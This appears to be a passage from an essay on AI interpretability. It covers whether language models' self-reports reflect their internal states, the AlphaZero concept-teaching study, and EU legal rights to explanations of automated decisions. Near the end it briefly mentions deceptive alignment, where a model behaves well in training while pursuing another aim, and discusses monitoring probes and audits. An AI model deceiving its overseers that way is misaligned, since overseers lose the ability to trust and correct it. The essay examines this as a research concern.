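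The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so we would expect them to affect reports. The stronger test started from the model's whole vector for a concept, found without the lens. The researchers split it into a part made of at most 16 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for the pure word directions. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. Most of what the model encodes about a concept therefore has little effect on whether it can name the concept.

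A report can depend on an internal state and still be false. The researchers repeated Lindsey's injection test but started the model's reply themselves with a claim to have detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already found "elephant" in the activations while the model was reading the question, so the word reflected a real state, though nobody had injected it. When they injected "lightning" instead, the model named lightning only where the reply called for the thought. This shows that the model can name a state, but not that it can tell an injected state from its own, because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection.

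The verbalisable states also affect a model's output when it reports nothing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the state for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens found 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the new states largely reversed the improvement. The states behind a model's reports therefore seem to overlap with those that guide its behaviour.

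But a model can do a task without using the states that its reports depend on. The researchers showed the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46 characters. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model only had to continue the passage, the same swap did not affect where it broke its lines, so it was using the line length through other states. Similarly, replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" made it report that a Spanish passage was in French, but it kept writing fluent Spanish.

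In these cases, a model could correctly describe the state its report comes from and still be wrong about what it is doing. The same may be true of addition. In another experiment, researchers swapped four kinds of concept, and the swaps of number words worked worst. The researchers suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the verbalisable states, or that the lens may use the wrong directions for those numbers. If the first explanation is right and also holds for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, that model's account of carrying the 1 would be based almost entirely on other people's explanations.

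Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position barely affected accuracy on sentiment classification and simple multiple-choice questions, but could reduce accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits METR's result, because the model seems to use the text for work it would otherwise do in these states, and the text then has to contain the steps.

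Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it misses many that need a phrase. The study took its framework from a theory of consciousness in the brain, which holds that a small amount of information becomes available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers and that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

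### Training a model to explain itself

A model trained mainly on people's explanations may explain its own workings badly because it has never had feedback on such explanations. Belinda Li and colleagues tried to provide that feedback in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used existing interpretability methods to find what a model's features respond to, how patching its activations changes its output, and which words in a prompt affect its answer. Then they trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as questions and answers, and tested the models on new ones.

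The trained models did reasonably well on new cases. To check whether they were just making educated guesses, the researchers also trained different models to explain the same network. A model generally explained itself better than another model explained it, even when the other was considerably more capable. In this version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, the insider had an advantage.

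Predicting the result of a patch is also a stricter task than naming an injected thought. The model must correctly predict how its output depends on its internal states, which is part of stating a procedure. But if the method that supplies the correct answers for training mislabels a feature, the model learns to repeat the mistake. And correct answers about single patches are not a procedure that someone could follow from start to finish. To state its procedure for addition, a model would have to describe the rough path and the last-digit path, and change its description when an experimenter disabled one of them.

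### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A model can explain itself only if it has words for what it does. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, has none. It learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach part of what it had learned to some of the world's best players.

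AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took positions in which the search preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated the two:

$$v \cdot h(\text{chosen line}) \;>\; v \cdot h(\text{rejected line})$$

They required this to hold for the successive positions along each line and used as few non-zero weights in *v* as possible. Each resulting direction was a candidate concept. It may have been a kind of plan, since it separated whole lines of play instead of single positions.

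The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then agreed more often with the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. Most candidates failed this test. The researchers counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from games between strong human players could.

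Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated several of the concepts. Next they studied the same positions with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated, and finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than they had in the first set. The researchers showed them only moves, without naming or describing the concepts.

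This suggests that people can learn at least some of what AlphaZero knows, even though nobody has a word for it. But four players is a very small sample, and they may have improved because they got used to the style of the puzzles or learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions would help separate these effects from learning the concepts. The grandmasters may also have learned something that only overlaps with the direction *v*, as the truth probes learned something that only overlapped with truth.

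Even if the grandmasters did learn the concept, nobody has yet stated it. The direction *v* is exact, and a computer can use it to score any position, but no person can follow it. The grandmasters can use what they learned, but the study did not require them to explain it. They have what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, like the ability to recognise a face. It lets them predict some of AlphaZero's moves, but not what the network would do if somebody changed its activations.

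Examples may still be the first step towards a statement. Chess players probably learn the meaning of "zugzwang", a position in which having to move is a disadvantage, as much from examples as from the definition. Suppose the grandmasters named one of AlphaZero's concepts, and each separately sorted new positions by whether the concept was present. If they agreed with one another and with the scores from *v*, the name would have a shared meaning, and they could begin to work out a definition. They would still need to test that definition, because a grandmaster's explanation of her own move is also a self-report, and she might explain a move she had learned from AlphaZero with a familiar but unrelated principle.

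John Hewitt, Been Kim (who also worked on the AlphaZero study) and colleagues developed a way to test such definitions for language models in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word, on examples of some property such as flattery or short answers. Then they asked the model what the word meant, put its definition into a prompt in place of the word, and checked whether the model's responses showed the same property.

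A definition that passes this test has predictive value regardless of how much access the model has to its own states. But some passing definitions contained what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the property but affect the model's answers in the same way. Such a definition uses ordinary words and works on the model, yet a person who read it would not learn what the new word means.

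## What transparency requires, and what can be supplied

A definition that steers a model but from which a reader learns nothing would not help someone the model had turned down for credit. She would want to know what counted against her and whether it was correct. The engineers who maintain the model would want to know where else it goes wrong. Both might call this "transparency", but they want different kinds of knowledge.

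### The algorithm, the code and the run

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data used.

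People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, and computed it with two standard software packages. They found only by comparing the results that the code contained errors their field had not known about. They had known the algorithm but not how the code implemented it. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments' stored data. Someone who understood both the algorithm and the code perfectly would still miss this without a record of the run.

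Run transparency is the easiest kind to get for a neural network, because an engineer can save the input and every activation without a stated procedure or any view about representation. Functional transparency requires a stated procedure, because knowing the algorithm amounts to having one. It doesn't strictly require representations, since someone can state how a multiplication table or one of Rodney Brooks's reflex-driven robots works.

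Most stated procedures for networks do involve variables, though, such as the type of the opening quotation mark. Structural transparency then means knowing which activations hold those variables and how the weights act on them. The information and use conditions matter here because an activation that carries the variable but affects nothing is not part of how the network does the task. The error condition matters less, since an engineer can repair a causal mediator without deciding whether it misrepresents anything.

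Creel, like Lillicrap and Kording, thinks that tracing every unit's response would not explain why a network classifies an image correctly. In her terms, such a network lacks functional transparency. Researchers have since supplied it for modular addition and for a few narrow tasks in language models.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Creel quotes, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. Whether a process is opaque therefore depends on who the person is, when they are asking, and what is relevant to them.

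Opacity is relative to a time because knowledge changes while the system stays the same. The network that multiplied modulo 113 was opaque to researchers until somebody described it in terms of exponents, though its weights had not changed. Opacity is also relative to a person, since a statistician can read a formula that means nothing to the applicant it scores. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. A list of 20,000 weights is opaque to everyone, but its opacity is still relative to people because it depends on how much a human being can keep in mind.

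Which information is relevant depends on the purpose. Creel's example is a program that diagnoses illnesses by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors. Doctors often distrust such programs, even ones that reduce errors, because they give no reasons. A tool called LIME can supply some. It makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the program on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum that matches the program's answers for records close to the original. The doctor then sees a short list of factors, such as sneezing and headache in favour of flu and no fatigue against it. The program itself contains no such list, but the doctor can check it against the patient. A full trace of the computation would be useless to her, though an engineer looking for a fault may need it.

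Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, similarly hold that the value of an explanation depends on its audience, and they list regulatory, scientific, industrial, developmental and social reasons for wanting one. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2016) questions the assumption that people who can see into a system can therefore understand and govern it.

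### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much a woman identified as CK was entitled to know about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the assessment, by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and CK asked for it.

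The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain more. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in 2019, but it gave no further explanation, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

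The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" means. The Court of Justice answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. It derived this from the purpose of the right to this information. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision and give their own view, and they cannot do either properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

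That purpose also explains why a formula is not enough. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By the same reasoning, a list of weights and a complete log of activations would both fail, although together they would give an engineer full knowledge of the run. The Court added that the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

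Trade secrets don't remove the duty either. A company that wants to protect one has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that normally ruled out access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law.

### Whether a large network could meet the ruling

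The Court's suggestion about changed data is easy to carry out, even for a network that nobody understands. Suppose an application form has 20 entries, and each could take ten other values. Trying every change to one entry takes 200 runs. Trying every change to two entries takes another 19,000, since there are 190 pairs of entries and 100 combinations for each. A computer can do this quickly for a typical scoring network. Nobody has to look inside the network, so this kind of explanation doesn't depend on whether the network uses representations or whether its procedure can be stated.

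However, a true statement of this kind can leave out what matters most. Take a made-up scoring rule that approves applicants with at least 40 points:

$$s = 20 + 4y - 15u$$

Here *y* is the number of years at the current address, and *u* is 1 if the applicant has an unpaid bill and has lived there for less than six years, and 0 otherwise. An applicant with five years and an unpaid bill gets 20 + 20 − 15 = 25 points and is refused. With six years she would have had 44 points, and with no unpaid bill 40, so either change would have reversed the decision. Suppose the company tells her only that one more year would have been enough. This is true, but she doesn't learn that the unpaid bill took 15 points off her score. If the record of the bill is a mistake, she lacks the one piece of information she could have used to contest the decision.

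The ruling partly remedies this by also requiring the company to make clear which data it used. A fuller remedy would be to report every change that reverses the result, or the shortest few if there are many. An authority allowed to run the model could check such a report without understanding the model.

A language model that reads an applicant's letters and bank statements is a harder case. These documents have no fixed list of entries to change, and rewording a sentence may alter the answer even when the facts stay the same. The company could ask the model for its reasons, but a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer, and the Court asked for the principles actually applied.

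The duty to be brief can also conflict with the duty to be accurate. The rotation formula for modular addition satisfies both, but a full list of a language model's heuristics for addition is too long, and a one-line summary of them is inaccurate. The Court did not say how much accuracy a company may give up for brevity. Until courts decide, a company that scores people with a large network can probably comply by describing the data it used and which changes to that data would have altered the result, but it runs a risk that a company with a simple scoring rule does not.

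### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under the current text, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can claim it when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring systems but excluding those that run critical infrastructure. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

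This right is wider than the GDPR's in that it also covers decisions a person takes with the system's help, but it requires less information about how the system works. A bank could describe the system's role by saying that a score below 40 sends an application to a loan officer, who refused this one because of two missed payments. No one would need to know how the network computes the score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must still be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

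Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch programme on algorithms and society, conclude that it matters only for people the GDPR's right does not cover. The GDPR's right did cover CK's case, although the phone company made the final decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice had held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily.

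The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed parts of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that duties the amendments don't address keep their dates.

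But the amended *Article 113* delays three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and one of those sections contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The amendments don't settle which reading is correct.

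### Using only models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by using a different kind of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that where decisions can do serious harm, organisations should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She objects to tools that explain one model with a simpler one. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original, so the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, and readers of the explanation don't know where.

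For example, under the made-up credit rule, moving from five years at an address to six raises the applicant's score by 19 points, from 25 to 44. A weighted sum fitted to those two cases would add 19 points for every year and predict 63 for seven years. The rule gives 48, because most of the 19-point increase came from the unpaid bill no longer counting.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age and number of offences. Her best-known example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. These three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used. They would probably satisfy the Court of Justice too, because they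 are short and are the actual procedure used to make the prediction.

Readable rules can still hide a fault in the data. Creel points out that arrest records reflect racial differences in how likely the police are to arrest somebody for the same crime. A defendant could read all three rules without learning this, since the problem is in how people collected the data.

The best objection to Rudin's proposal is that it fails when the input is an image, sound or text. Comparing a handwritten digit with the average picture of each digit is easy to explain, but a small trained network makes far fewer mistakes. If the task were finding tumours, a similar gap in accuracy would mean many missed cancers, and most patients would presumably prefer the network. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples and show the user which examples matched. But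 a trained network still determines what counts as a match, so these classifiers are still partly opaque. For credit scoring, where the data are a few dozen entries with plain meanings, her argument is hard to reject.

### Relying on a track record

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think people can be justified in trusting an opaque system without an explanation of how it works. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), which concerns computer simulations, they argue that a result deserves trust if the process that produced it reliably gives good results. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software, comparing its output with measurements, and testing whether results survive small changes in the assumptions, as well as from past successes and failures and expert judgement. Similarly, doctors had prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

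This seems right as far as it goes, and it fits how engineers approve most complex machines. But a system is reliable only over some range of cases, and a record of success doesn't show where that range ends. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark had an excellent record on pictures from its own collection. Suppose 95 of every 100 test pictures of horses carried the watermark and the classifier recognised only those. It would find 95% of the horses in the test and none in a collection without watermarks. Durán and Formanek could answer that testing with altered pictures would have exposed this, but somebody first has to suspect the watermark, and looking inside the network is one way to come to suspect it. So even an incomplete account of the workings is evidence about reliability as well as an alternative to it.

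A track record is also of little use to CK. A score that is right for 98% of applicants may be wrong for her, and she cannot learn from the percentage which of her data to dispute. A system's reliability can justify a company in using it and a doctor in following its advice without giving the affected person what the GDPR promises.

### Asking no more of machines than of people

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan suspect that demands for transparency impose a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they point out that judges and officials cannot describe the processes in their brains that led to a decision. People instead accept explanations in terms of reasons, beliefs and goals, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at that level should be enough for machines.

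Their premise about people is well supported, for instance by Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. The GDPR also treats the two cases differently. The right CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a clerk who had refused her on a hunch would not have owed her such an explanation under that provision.

The best reply is that an official's reasons, even when they describe her psychology poorly, let other people check her decision and hold her to the same standard in later cases. If a loan officer writes that she refused an application because of two unpaid bills, a colleague can check the bills, and the applicant can object if someone with the same bills was approved. A sentence generated to accompany a network's score gives no assurance about later cases unless somebody checks that the score depends on the reason given. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was also a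 generated explanation that needed checking.

Two practical differences also justify asking more of machines. Researchers can rerun a network with one entry changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a judge. One loan officer's prejudice affects the few hundred people she sees, while a fault in a widely used model affects everyone it scores. Zerilli and colleagues are still right about the extreme demand, since a rule forbidding any system whose procedure nobody could fully state would also disqualify the people who now make the decisions.

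### Checking a system in use

Interpretability research can contribute most where running a model on changed inputs can't settle the question. The GDPR restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A credit-scoring network might infer ethnicity from a name and an address even if the form doesn't ask for it, and an auditor would then have no entry to change. The auditor could use a test that researchers have applied to grammatical number: train a probe to predict ethnicity from the network's activations, erase the direction it finds, and see whether the scores change more than they do after a random edit of the same size.

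Training the probe requires data on people whose ethnicity the auditor knows, and collecting such data used to be legally difficult. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the 2026 amendments broadened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias.

A large effect on the scores would be good evidence that the network uses what the probe found. It would not show that the probe found ethnicity rather than something that may be correlated with it in the data, such as average neighbourhood income. What the internal state is about would matter under a law that forbids the use of ethnicity itself, but not under one concerned only with effects on different groups. A small effect would be weaker evidence that the network does not use the information, since it might hold the same information elsewhere.

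Interpretability can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Creel describes how Google researchers examined an image classifier by starting from random noise and repeatedly keeping whichever small change most raised the network's score for "dumbbell". The final images showed dumbbells with arms attached, probably because the training pictures often showed someone lifting one. The researchers could not trace the mistake to particular units and repair them. The usual remedy is to retrain the network on pictures of dumbbells without arms. The explanation was partial but still useful, because it suggested a fault that the researchers could confirm and correct by other means.

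Large language models need monitoring after release as well, and a probe that reads activations during each conversation can do this with little computation. Its usefulness depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose 100 conversations in a million involve attempted fraud, and the probe catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half of the alarms correct. A probe with the 1% rate can pick out conversations for closer inspection, but a company that cut off every customer it flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

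In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think behavioural tests alone are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. This is a reason to look inside models, but they find it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They list several risks of relying on interpretability, including false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding, failure once a system is in use, and exploitation by attackers. They treat interpretability as one method among several.

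Regulators should worry most about false confidence. Atakishiyev and colleagues hope that good explanations will foster trust, but an explanation can raise trust whether or not it is accurate. A company might show an auditor one circuit that reproduces its model's decisions on a test set and contains nothing objectionable. Several different circuits can often reproduce those decisions equally well, and the auditor has seen only the one the company chose.

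An honest search can also mislead if it finds nothing. When researchers discover that a classifier depends on a watermark, they can remove the watermark and see whether the classifier fails. They have no comparable check for a report that a model contains no hidden shortcut. Suppose an auditor found no sign of a problem using a method like Lindsey and colleagues' tracing, which gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts. The result would be reassuring about the prompts the method could explain, but the auditor would have to rely on ordinary testing for the other three quarters.
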